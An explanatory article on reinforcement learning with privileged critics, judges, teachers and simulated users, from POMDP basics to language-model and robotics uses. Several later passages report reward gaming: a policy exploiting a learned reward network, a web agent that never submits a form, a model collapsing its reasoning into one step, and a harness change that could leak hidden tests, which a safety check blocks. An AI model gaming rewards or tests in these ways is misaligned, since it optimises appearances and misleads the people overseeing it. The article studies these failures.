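# Training with privileged critics: reinforcement learning in which the judge sees what the agent cannot

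## Reinforcement learning when part of the situation is hidden

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, something scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and an update rule makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Engineers have used it to train robots, game-playing programs and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots.

Often the program has to act without some of the facts that determine how well it does. A robot gets a camera image but not the exact position of an object hidden behind a box. A chatbot gets a one-line request from a user who has more in mind. During training, though, those facts may be available, because a simulator computed the position or someone scripted the user's part. They are privileged information if another part of the training system receives them and the acting program never does.

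The best-known way to use such facts is the asymmetric actor-critic method. The actor, more often called the policy, chooses actions based on what it can observe. The critic, whose inputs include the extra facts, predicts how much reward is still to come. The critic only helps the policy learn, and engineers discard it when training ends. It differs from a judge, which assigns the reward, and from a teacher, whose outputs the policy copies.

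### States, observations and beliefs

The standard model of acting on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It came out of operations research, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, carried it over into artificial intelligence. A POMDP consists of:

- a set of states $S$, the possible ways the world can be;
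- a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$;
- a set of observations $\Omega$;
- an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to $s'$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the agent could read the state directly, the last two items would be unnecessary and the problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process. Here it cannot, and the hidden state consists of the facts in the state that affect the outcome but that the policy does not receive.

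Kaelbling and colleagues' running example is a robot in an office building where many corridor junctions look alike. A robot that reacts only to its latest observation will do the same thing at every junction that looks the same, so it will go wrong at one of them if the goal lies left of one and right of another. It needs memory to tell them apart. The history $h_t$ is everything the policy has observed and done up to step $t$ of an episode, and a policy $\pi(a \mid h)$ gives the probability of each action after each history. Baisero and Amato (2022) point out in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that, in general, a policy may need the whole history to act as well as possible. For a language model, the history is the text so far, including the model's own output, and each action adds one token (a word or a piece of one).

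The policy is trained to get a high return, which is the total reward from a given point to the end of the episode. Researchers often shrink later rewards using a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. In language model training, $\gamma$ is normally 1, and the formulas below omit it.

A history can get long, and there is a compact substitute for it. The belief $b$ assigns a probability to every state, given the history. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

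$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum covers all the ways of arriving in $s'$, the factor in front weights them by how well $s'$ fits the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues work this through for a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look alike. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and a robot that hits the end of the corridor stays put. The robot starts on one of the three ordinary squares, with equal probability. If it moves east and does not find the goal, its belief becomes 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. If it moves east again and still does not find the goal, the probability of the fourth square rises to 0.736. The robot now has a fairly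 good idea of where it is, although it has seen nothing distinctive.

Given a correctly computed belief, no further detail of the past would improve a prediction of the present state. Language models do not compute beliefs explicitly. They take the history as input, and any inference about the hidden state happens inside the network.

The model treats actions that gather information the same way as actions that change the world. Asking for directions, for example, carries a penalty for the delay and changes the agent's belief. The classic illustration is the tiger problem, from the same paper. An agent faces two closed doors. One hides a tiger, and opening that door carries a penalty of 100. The other hides a reward of 10. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time.

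Opening a door at random earns (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average, so listening is much better. After listening once, the agent is 85% confident, but opening the safer-looking door still loses 6.5 on average because the penalty for finding the tiger is so large. Two sounds from the same side raise the confidence to about 97%, and opening the other door then earns about 6.7 on average. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until the sounds from one side outnumber those from the other by two. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the lead has to be five. Gathering information makes sense only when it raises the reward the agent can expect by more than the penalty for gathering it.

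### The policy gradient

Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the planner is given the transition, observation and reward functions, but these are usually unavailable in reinforcement learning. A learning algorithm starts with a policy $\pi_\theta$ whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, and looks for changes to $\theta$ that raise the average return $J(\theta)$. The gradient of $J$ gives the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ raises $J$ fastest.

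The derivation takes only a few steps, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, goes through them in full. The average return is a sum over all possible episodes, each one's total reward multiplied by its probability. Changing $\theta$ does not alter the reward of any particular episode, only how probable the episode is. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the whole sum turns into an average over episodes, and averages are something one can estimate by running the policy. Now take the logarithm of an episode's probability. It splits into a term for the starting state, terms for the policy's choices, and terms for the environment's responses. Only the policy's choices depend on $\theta$. Everything else drops out. Since no action can influence rewards that came before it, each action needs to answer only for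 later ones, and the result is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

where $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ on. In words: run some episodes, find for every action the change in $\theta$ that would make it more probable, and apply that change in proportion to the return that followed.

Lambert writes this formula for a policy that observes the state. Baisero and Amato's version, for partial observability, replaces the state with the history. The hidden state drops out of the formula, so a policy can learn from its own histories and rewards alone. Researchers have long known this. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (2025), a reissue of a conference paper from 2000, gives an algorithm that approximates the gradient from a single run, without knowing the underlying state and while storing only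 two numbers per policy parameter. Computing the rewards may well require hidden facts, but the method works without a critic that knows the hidden state. A better-informed critic is therefore worth having only if it helps the policy learn better or faster.

### Baselines, advantages and bootstrapping

The raw estimate can be improved a lot because it is extremely noisy. Engineers can run only a limited number of episodes per update, and returns vary for reasons unrelated to the action in question. The noise is worse with language models, since the reward is often just a 0 or 1 at the end of a long answer.

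The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, which is a prediction of the return, from the actual return. If all returns in a task lie between 90 and 110, the raw formula pushes up the probability of every action the policy tries, and good actions gain on bad ones only because they are pushed slightly harder. Subtracting 100 makes the formula push down the actions that do worse than usual. A baseline that depends only on the history leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all actions sum to one and the extra pushes therefore cancel out on average.

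A natural baseline is the value function $V(h)$, the average return the policy earns after history $h$. Nobody knows it exactly, so engineers train a second network, the critic, to predict it. The advantage of an action $a$ is the average return after taking $a$ minus the average return over all the policy's choices at that point. Ideally, the update would use this advantage, which is positive for actions better than the policy's normal behaviour and negative for worse ones. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) state in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that weighting actions by the true advantage gives almost the lowest possible noise.

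The true advantage is unknown too. One way to estimate it is to wait for the end of the episode and subtract the critic's prediction from the actual return. Another is to look just one step ahead and compute the one-step prediction error (the "temporal difference error" of the technical literature):

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$. If the critic predicted 0.5 before the action and 0.6 after it, and no reward arrived in between, the action seems to have helped by 0.1. This estimate is available before the episode ends. Using the critic's prediction in place of the actual later rewards is called bootstrapping. It removes the noise of everything that happens later, but it makes the policy's training depend on the critic being right.

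The parameter $\lambda$ sets the mixture. Schulman and colleagues' generalized advantage estimation adds up the one-step errors from the present step on, with each later error counting for less:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

For example, an episode might last three steps and end with a reward of 1, with the critic predicting 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 before the three actions. The one-step errors are then 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 0$, the first action gets a credit of 0.1, which relies entirely on the critic's prediction at the next step. With $\lambda = 1$, the errors add up to 0.5, which is the final reward minus the first prediction, because the intermediate predictions cancel out. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the credit is 0.275.

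The critic thus has two uses, and its errors affect them differently. Errors in the baseline only add noise, because with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate points in the right direction on average however inaccurate the critic is. When the critic is used for bootstrapping, its errors introduce bias, a systematic error that collecting more episodes does not remove. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise, since it can leave the policy at a poor solution even with unlimited data.

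The critic's accuracy matters more in long episodes. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95, the actual return has a weight of only about 0.6% in the estimate for an action 100 steps from the end, and the critic's predictions account for the rest. The weight shrinks further as episodes get longer, and a language model's answer can run to thousands of tokens.

### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the standard algorithm with a learned critic. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* to use each batch of episodes for several updates, which is risky because the policy drifts away from the one that produced the data. PPO tracks the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and under the old one. It clips this ratio, so an action stops contributing to the update once its ratio has moved more than about 20% in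 the direction the advantage favours. The critic learns at the same time by minimizing its squared prediction error, and its predictions are used to compute the advantages with the $\lambda$ formula. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at 20% and −0.39 without clipping.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains without a critic. PPO's critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory when the policy is a language model, and it is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token earns a reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) therefore introduced a simpler baseline, the average reward of a group of answers sampled for the same question (64 in the paper's experiments). The advantage of an answer is its reward minus that average, divided by the group's standard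 deviation. If 16 of 64 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a good step in a failed solution is discouraged as much as the mistake that followed it. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

GRPO took over much of the open research on language models after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, did well with it. In the more than 1,200 training runs reported in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), whether dropping the critic helped depended on the batch size and the task. PPO generally led when each update used few episodes, because noise hurts most then. Larger batches reduce the noise but not the critic's bias, so GRPO caught up. On short maths problems, GRPO overtook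 the PPO variant that relied most on bootstrapping once batches reached 1,024 answers, but it only drew level with the variants that relied on it less. For agents working at a computer terminal, in episodes of up to 64 turns, GRPO did not draw level until the largest batch tested, 2,048 episodes, and each terminal setting had only one training run.

These results don't establish how useful an ordinary critic is, because the critics in the study received privileged inputs, such as the reference answer and a worked solution in the maths runs. The results do suggest that critics matter most when episodes are long and resource-intensive, as they increasingly are in language-model training.

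### Why training can know more than deployment does

None of these algorithms requires the critic to have the same inputs as the policy, so the critic can use facts hidden from the policy if those facts are available during training. Only the policy has to run after training, which is why Baisero and Amato call the critic "merely a training construct". The same is true of anything else that exists only to produce a training signal.

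Simulators are the oldest source of privileged information. A simulator must track the full state to run, including the parts its artificial camera does not show, and engineers can read those parts out. Game software also tracks what lies beyond a player's view. Some game-playing systems gave their critics the hidden state of the game, and *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) cites them as precedents for giving extra inputs to the critics of language models.

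With language models, the extra facts are more often in the dataset. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the rule-based rewards used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first stage of the DeepSeek-R1 project, in which a program matched the final answer or executed the code. Matching requires a reference answer for every question, which a critic can also see. *Le Critique* (2026) adds grading rubrics and the other answers in the same group, with their rewards, to the information a critic can have.

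In conversations, the hidden fact can be the user's goal. Real users are too slow and expensive for the number of conversations that reinforcement learning needs, so engineers often use a simulated user, a program (usually another language model) that plays the user's part. They give it a written goal, perhaps with preferences to mention only if asked, while the assistant, the language model in training, sees only the messages. The training system can read the goal just as it can read the position of a simulated robot arm.

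The last two cases differ because a sufficiently capable policy could work out the answer to a maths problem from the problem itself, but a user's request may not determine their goal. When a request has two equally plausible meanings, reasoning alone can't establish which one the user meant, so the assistant has to ask.

### The ask-or-guess example

A small problem of this kind makes the arithmetic easy to follow. A user wants either A or B, with equal probability, and opens with the same message in both cases. The assistant has two options:

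- It can guess at once. The reward is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- It can ask which one the user wants. Asking costs 0.1. The user answers truthfully, and the assistant then delivers the right thing for a reward of 1.

The user's goal is the hidden state of the POMDP. When the agent chooses, its history contains only the opening message, and its belief assigns probability one half to A and one half to B. Asking is like listening in the tiger problem, except that one question reveals the goal with certainty.

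Guessing earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, while asking earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 whichever goal the user has.

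## Four places where hidden information can enter training

In the ask-or-guess example, the assistant doesn't know the user's goal. Engineers can give that information to any of four other parts of the training system: a critic, a judge, a teacher or a simulated user. The effect on the assistant depends on which part receives it.

| Role | What it outputs | How the output reaches the policy | Does it change which policy is best? |
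|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | A prediction of the return | The update rule subtracts it from the actual return | No, if it serves only as a baseline and its extra facts do not depend on the current action |
| Judge | The reward | The update rule makes highly rewarded actions more likely | Yes. The best policy is the one that earns the most from the judge |
| Teacher | Actions, or probabilities for them | The policy learns to match them | Yes. Matching the teacher becomes the goal, alone or alongside the reward |
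| Simulated user | Messages | They become part of the policy's history | Yes. It determines what the policy can find out |

One program can fill several roles. For example, a language model can act as a simulated user when it writes the user's messages, then as a judge when it scores the conversation to assign the reward.

### The four roles in the ask-or-guess example

Suppose that, midway through training, the assistant asks half the time, guesses A 35% of the time and guesses B 15% of the time. It then earns 0.8 on average with users who want A and 0.6 with users who want B. A critic with access to the goal can learn to predict these two numbers, and the update rule subtracts them from the rewards. Asking then has an advantage of 0.1 with the A users and 0.3 with the B users, or 0.2 on average. Guessing A has an advantage of 0.2 with the A users and −0.6 with the B users, and guessing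 B has −0.8 and 0.4, so both average −0.2. Asking is still better than guessing by 0.4, the same as without a critic. This gap would remain even if the critic's predictions were badly wrong, because any other pair of predictions would shift the average for all three actions by the same amount.

This works because the user's goal was fixed before the assistant acted. *Le Critique* gives the general condition that the extra facts must be independent of the current action, given the history. A reference answer meets this condition, but the reward the current answer receives does not. A critic with access to that reward would predict it perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

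The judge in this example needs the goal to tell a right guess from a wrong one. A judge that has only the conversation might give full marks to any plausible result. Guessing would then earn 1 and asking 0.9, so the assistant would learn to guess. The learning algorithm is the same with either judge, but the best policy is different.

When a judge does use hidden facts, the policy can respond only to the average of its verdicts. For an action $a$ after a given history, that average is

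$$\sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a)$$

where $b$ is the belief after that history. For a guess, the average is 0.5. A policy with access to the goal could earn 1 every time, but Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* that the target remains the best policy among those that act on the history alone, since only such a policy can run after training. Here that policy earns 0.9.

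A teacher that knows the goal has no reason to ask the user for it. It delivers A to some users and B to others, even when their opening messages are identical. A student that copies it learns to deliver each half the time and earns only 0.5. This shortfall is called the imitation gap. Teachers can use feedback on the finished answer, which critics must not have. In some self-distillation methods, a model given such feedback as extra context teaches the same model without it. But matching the teacher's probabilities is a new objective, and *Le Critique* notes that it changes which policy is best.

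A simulated user is part of the environment. In POMDP terms, it helps determine the transitions and observations but not the reward rule. If its reply names the right goal with probability $p$, asking earns $p - 0.1$, which is better than guessing only when $p$ exceeds 0.6. If the simulated user instead reveals the goal in its opening message, the assistant can earn 1 immediately without learning to ask, and it may then do badly with real users who are less forthcoming.

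### Extra rewards that leave the goal alone

Engineers often add small rewards for progress because a single reward at the end teaches slowly. Some of these additions change the best policy and others do not. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, establishes the dividing line. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and for each move from $s$ to $s'$ add the bonus

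$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is the potential (with a discount factor, the first term is $\gamma\Phi(s')$). Over an episode the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If every final state has potential zero, all episodes with the same start receive the same total bonus, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Apart from simple rescaling, any other addition can make a worse policy score best, unless more is known about the environment.

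The one-step prediction errors of the previous section are rewards plus a bonus of this form, with the critic's prediction as the potential. In this way, a critic can supply information at every step without becoming a judge. The potential may depend on facts the policy cannot see, because the bonus still cancels.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a task or chain of reasoning, while an ordinary judge scores only the outcome. Whether the step scores change the training goal depends on how engineers use them.

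*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats such models as a case of potential-based reward shaping, where $\Phi$ is the fraction of valid reasoning steps, and concludes that the best policy still maximizes the correctness of the final answer. This holds if engineers reward the change in $\Phi$ at each step and set $\Phi$ to zero at the end. Otherwise, the final value of $\Phi$ stays in the total reward, and the policy is also rewarded for steps that look valid, whether or not the answer is right.

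Simply adding the scores is worse. If every good step earns 0.1, ten needless steps earn as much as a correct answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a web agent that kept filling in fields and never submitted the form, because each field earned a reward. Rewarding steps only in successful episodes stops this, but early in training no episodes succeed, so the policy again has nothing to learn from.

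*Stop Summation* (2025) reports a subtler failure. The training code compared each response's process rewards with a baseline that, other things equal, subtracted more from responses with more steps, so the model learned to write everything as one long step. Because the baseline depended on how many steps the policy chose to write, it violated the condition under which a baseline leaves the training goal unchanged. In another failure, the model drifted into replying "Thank you." or nothing at all. To remedy this, the researchers added a reward for verifiably correct answers.

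The distinction between critic and judge is hardest to see in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025). The agent plays ALFWorld, a text game with household goals such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Choudhury runs the current policy, averages the returns that follow each action in each situation, and trains a network to predict these averages. That network is by definition a critic. But it becomes a judge in the next stage, where its output is used as the reward: the policy is trained to produce actions that the network scores highly, while staying close to the previous policy.

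Over three rounds, with a newly trained network each time, a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 64.9% to 88.1%. But when Choudhury continued training against a network fitted to 10,000 episodes, success fell from 82% to 70% after step 400 while the network's scores kept rising. Scores from several networks trained on different parts of the data all rose in the same way, so they did not reveal the problem. The network had the same history as the policy, so no privileged information was involved. Success fell because the policy was trained to raise the network's predictions and learned to exploit their errors. If the predictions had been used only as a baseline, the same errors would only have added noise.

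### Hidden tests and rubrics

Hidden unit tests are one kind of judge. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes and feature requests from real software projects, an agent gets a written description of the problem and must produce code that passes tests it cannot read. If such tests were used as rewards in training, the best policy would be the one that satisfied every detail they check, including details nobody mentioned to the agent. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a test that required the exact wording of a warning, which the developers had settled on in a discussion the agent could not see.

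Such cases are common. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of the company's models often failed. In 35.5% of them, the tests enforced unstated implementation details, and in another 18.8% they checked for functionality missing from the description. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the intended replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken, partly for the same reasons. When tests check for unstated requirements, the agent faces the ask-or-guess problem but can't ask. Training on such tasks could teach it which wording developers usually choose, but not to find out what a particular task requires.

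Tests are privileged only while they stay out of the policy's input. *CoHARL* (2026) trains a coding agent while another component rewrites its harness, the code that assembles the agent's context and runs its tools. That component could copy the hidden tests into the context, and the agent could then write code for those tests alone. A safety check looks for attempts to do this. In one six-round search, it rejected all six proposed changes as attempts to restore access to the tests.

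A rubric shown only to the grader is also privileged information. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) built questions from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. An 8-billion-parameter policy answers from the question alone, while a fixed language model grades the answer using the source passage and five to ten weighted criteria. The reward is the fraction of available points the answer earns. If a correct conclusion is worth three points and a necessary caveat two, an answer with only the conclusion earns 0.6 and one with only the caveat earns 0.4, and swapping the weights would reverse these scores.

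*Le Critique* suggests giving the same rubric to a critic instead. Changing the rubric's weights would then alter the critic's predictions and perhaps the speed of learning, but not which answer is better. It therefore matters which outputs a hidden document affects, and it can affect more than one.

### Other meanings of "asymmetric"

Papers on language models also use "asymmetric" for differences unrelated to hidden information. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando Ceron and colleagues train a large policy with several much smaller critics, each trained on a separate portion of the prompts. The word refers to the difference in size, and the critics receive no information that the policy lacks. Compared with ordinary PPO, the small critics raised performance by more than 6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and by about 3% for two larger ones.

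*Asymmetric Actor–Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) departs further from the usual meaning of asymmetric actor–critic. The actor is a proprietary model whose weights never change. While the system is serving a user, a smaller open model, the critic, reads the conversation and the actor's proposed next step. It then approves the step or writes a correction, which the actor uses to revise the step before it takes effect. The critic does not predict return, it stays in use at deployment, and any training is applied to it and not to the actor. It reads the same conversation as the actor, so it has no privileged information at run time. In tests on customer service and travel planning, open critics with up to 32 billion parameters did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 in the same role, or better. These results are evidence that a small model can catch a larger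 model's errors, but they provide little evidence about whether hidden information helps a policy learn.

### Where the idea came from

The name "privileged information" comes from a branch of machine learning that involves no actions or rewards. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, developed an earlier proposal in which each training example comes with extra material, such as an explanation or a comment, that the trained program won't have when it makes predictions. In an example from Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, a program predicts the result of an operation from what doctors know beforehand. The records of past patients also describe complications during surgery and symptoms in the following weeks, which training can use but the trained program cannot. The goal is still to make as few wrong predictions as possible from the ordinary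 inputs.

Vapnik and Izmailov also explain why the extra material might help. In their theory, the error bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ examples if some available rule classifies all of them correctly, but only to $1/\sqrt{n}$ if none does. By their estimate, the first case needs 320 examples where the second needs 100,000. In the second case, their learning method, the support vector machine, must estimate how far each example violates the rule. A teacher who supplied those amounts would restore the faster rate. Real teachers don't know them, but a pathologist's report on a biopsy image may help to predict them. The "teacher" here supplies explanations, unlike the teachers in the table, whose behaviour the student copies. This information is more like a critic's, because it makes learning easier without changing the goal.

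Reinforcement learning arrived at a similar idea through teams of agents. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) traces the idea to economists' work on team decisions in the 1950s and 1960s, and then to computer planning, where one planner worked out a strategy for a team whose members would later act only on what each could observe. In reinforcement learning, the idea came to mean that training may use any information, provided each agent can act without it afterwards. Amato notes that nobody has formally defined the approach.

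Two papers from 2017 made the critic the main way to bring hidden information into training. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) gave each agent a critic that received the observations and actions of all the agents, while the agent itself received only its own observations. They did this partly because the other agents keep changing as they learn, which makes the rules of the environment appear to change. When the critic receives every agent's actions, those rules stay the same even as the agents learn.

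*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) uses one critic for a whole team, with access to the full state where available, to work out how much each agent contributed. The critic estimates the value of the team's joint action. To calculate one agent's credit, the method keeps the other agents' actions fixed and averages the estimated values of all the actions that agent could have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each. It then subtracts this average from the value of the joint action. If the joint action is worth 10 and the agent was equally likely to pick an alternative worth 6, the average is 8 and its credit is 2. As with any proper baseline, the subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged.

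Critics like these became standard in multi-agent work, and Pinto and colleagues named the single-robot version asymmetric actor-critic. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) proved that a critic with every agent's history makes updates noisier than one with a single agent's history but gives the same average gradient, so it cannot fix failures of cooperation by itself. The paper also proved that a critic that receives the true state and no history can push the policy in the wrong direction.

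## Critics that see only the hidden state

A state-only critic receives the true state and no history. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) used this kind of critic and made privileged critics popular in robotics. The researchers wanted a robot arm to work from camera images. Training on a physical arm is slow and can damage it, so they trained in a simulator, but images are hard to learn from even there. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers, whereas the full state of their simplest task contains four. A policy that needs those four numbers is of little use on a real robot, which has only the camera. They therefore gave the state to the critic and the images to the actor.

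### How the algorithm works

Pinto and colleagues built on deep deterministic policy gradient. Unlike the algorithms described so far, it uses a policy that outputs a single action, such as a velocity, instead of a probability for each action. Its critic $Q(s,a)$ predicts the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Because actions are continuous, the program can calculate how a small change in the action would affect the prediction, and it adjusts the policy to raise the prediction. The critic here is more than a baseline, because the policy's whole learning signal comes through it.

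Training repeats these steps:

1. The simulator picks a starting state and a goal, and renders an image of the goal.
2. At each of 50 time steps, it renders the current state as an image. The actor chooses an action from this image and the goal image. To make the robot try new things, the program substitutes a random action 20% of the time and otherwise adds a little noise.
3. The program stores the step in a memory called the replay buffer. Each entry holds the action, the reward, and both the state and the image from before and after the action. It also holds the goal in both forms.
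4. The program draws a random batch of stored steps. The critic gets the states and learns to match the target $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the actor would take there, and $\gamma$ is 0.98.
5. The actor gets the images from the same batch and learns to choose actions that the critic rates more highly.

The critic's target contains its own prediction for the next state, so it learns by bootstrapping.

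The reward was 1 when the object was close enough to the goal and 0 otherwise, so an untrained robot would almost never receive a reward. Pinto and colleagues therefore used hindsight experience replay, which stores each step a second time with the goal replaced by a state the robot reached later in the episode. An attempt that missed its original goal then also serves as an example of reaching a different one.

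### The robot experiments

Pinto and colleagues used three simulated tasks: moving a particle to a point on a plane, moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a point, and picking up a block with a simulated Fetch robot and holding it at a given place in the air. They ran each method five times. On the particle and block tasks, the state-only critic gave much better results than a critic that received the same images as the actor.

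Pinto and colleagues also trained an expert on the full state until it performed the task perfectly, then trained an image-based policy to imitate it. This policy learned faster at first but levelled off below the one trained with the state-only critic. They suggest that the expert may have relied on information missing from the images.

For the move to a real Fetch arm, they varied the textures, lighting and camera position in the simulator, so that the real camera's images would look like one more variation. They did no training on real data. Each policy got five attempts at each of three tasks:

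| Training method | Pick up block | Push block forward | Move block to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-only critic with hindsight replay | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Same, without hindsight replay | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Image critic with hindsight replay | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Imitation of the full-state expert | 3/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| State-only critic, no variation in rendering | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| State-only critic, fixed camera position in training | 0/5 | 0/5 | 4/5 |

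Five attempts is a small number, but 15 successes out of 15, compared with none, is unlikely to be luck. The table also shows that the critic was only one of several things the robot needed. Without varied rendering, the policy succeeded every time in the simulator but never on the real arm.

### Later uses

The design spread quickly. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) cites work on fusion plasma control, drone racing and the driving game Gran Turismo as successes that benefited greatly from asymmetric learning, usually through the critic.

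A more recent case is Ace, a table tennis robot from Sony AI, described in *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026). Cameras around the court measure the ball's position and spin, with some noise and delay. In training, the critic receives the ball's true state from the simulator, while the policy receives the last few noisy measurements and chooses an action every 32 milliseconds. In April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals. Between February and April 2026, it beat seven ranked professionals, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026).

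Those matches tested the whole machine, including its custom-built arm and cameras, so they give little evidence of how much the critic contributed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025) has a cleaner comparison, from a robot hand learning to drive screws in simulation. Rewards were highest when both the policy and the critic had privileged information, noticeably lower when only the critic had it, and lower still when neither did. Longer training did not close the gaps. On this task, giving privileged information to the critic alone provided only part of the benefit.

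### What the state leaves out

In most of these tasks, the robot does not have to act to gather information. Ace's cameras, for example, follow the ball whatever the arm does. Baisero and Amato asked what happens to a state-only critic when the policy has to gather information and remember it.

A critic predicts future reward, which depends on how the environment changes and how the agent acts. The transition probabilities depend only on the state and the action, but a policy with memory chooses its actions based on its history, so the state alone is not enough to predict the reward. For example, two robots may be at the same junction in identical buildings, but only one passed a sign earlier and knows the way. Their states are the same, so a state-only critic has to make the same prediction for both, although the robot that passed the sign is much more likely to arrive.

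Baisero and Amato analysed this critic in an ordinary policy-gradient method whose policy has memory. The critic's prediction $V(s)$ replaces $V(h)$ in the one-step prediction error. They proved three things about $V(s)$.

**It is generally ill-defined.** The average return from a state depends on how likely the policy is to take each action there. The policy acts on histories, so that probability is

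$$\Pr(a \mid s) = \sum_h \Pr(h \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

The probability $\Pr(h \mid s)$ that the history so far is $h$, given that the present state is $s$, has no definite value. Histories at step $t$ are $t$ steps long, but the state alone does not determine $t$, and a POMDP defines no probability distribution over histories of every length at once.

Training still runs, but the critic fits whatever mixture of histories the recent episodes contain, so its target keeps shifting with the data. Baisero and Amato do not expect this to be catastrophic on every task. Adding the step number to the critic's input would make the value well-defined, though the critic would then have to generalise across steps as well as states.

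**A state-only critic is generally biased even when it is well-defined.** If $V(s)$ were unbiased, averaging it over the belief after history $h$ would give the true history value $V(h)$. Baisero and Amato give a counterexample. A hidden state is either good or bad, with equal probability, and never changes. The good state always produces the observation "good", while the bad state produces "good" or "bad" at random. The agent earns 1 whenever it chooses the action "good", and its policy is to repeat its latest observation. Because this policy has no memory, $V(s)$ is well-defined. The agent earns 1 per step in the good state and 0.5 per step on average in the bad one.

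Suppose the first observation is "good". The agent's belief is two thirds good and one third bad, so the averaged state value includes 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 5/6 for the present step. But the agent has observed "good" and will certainly choose "good", which earns 1. The average is too low by 1/6, whatever the discount factor, because it includes the possibility of an observation that the history rules out.

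A general proof shows that a critic that sees only the hidden state can be wrong when the policy has memory. The proof uses two histories that leave the agent with the same belief but lead the policy to act differently. In one of Baisero and Amato's mazes, for example, an agent that turns left four times ends up facing the same way, and knowing the same things, as one that turns right four times. A half-trained policy may still act differently after each history and earn different returns. Averaging $V(s)$ over the belief gives both histories the same value, so if their expected returns differ, that value is wrong for at least one of them. Adding the step number would not help here because the two histories are equally long.

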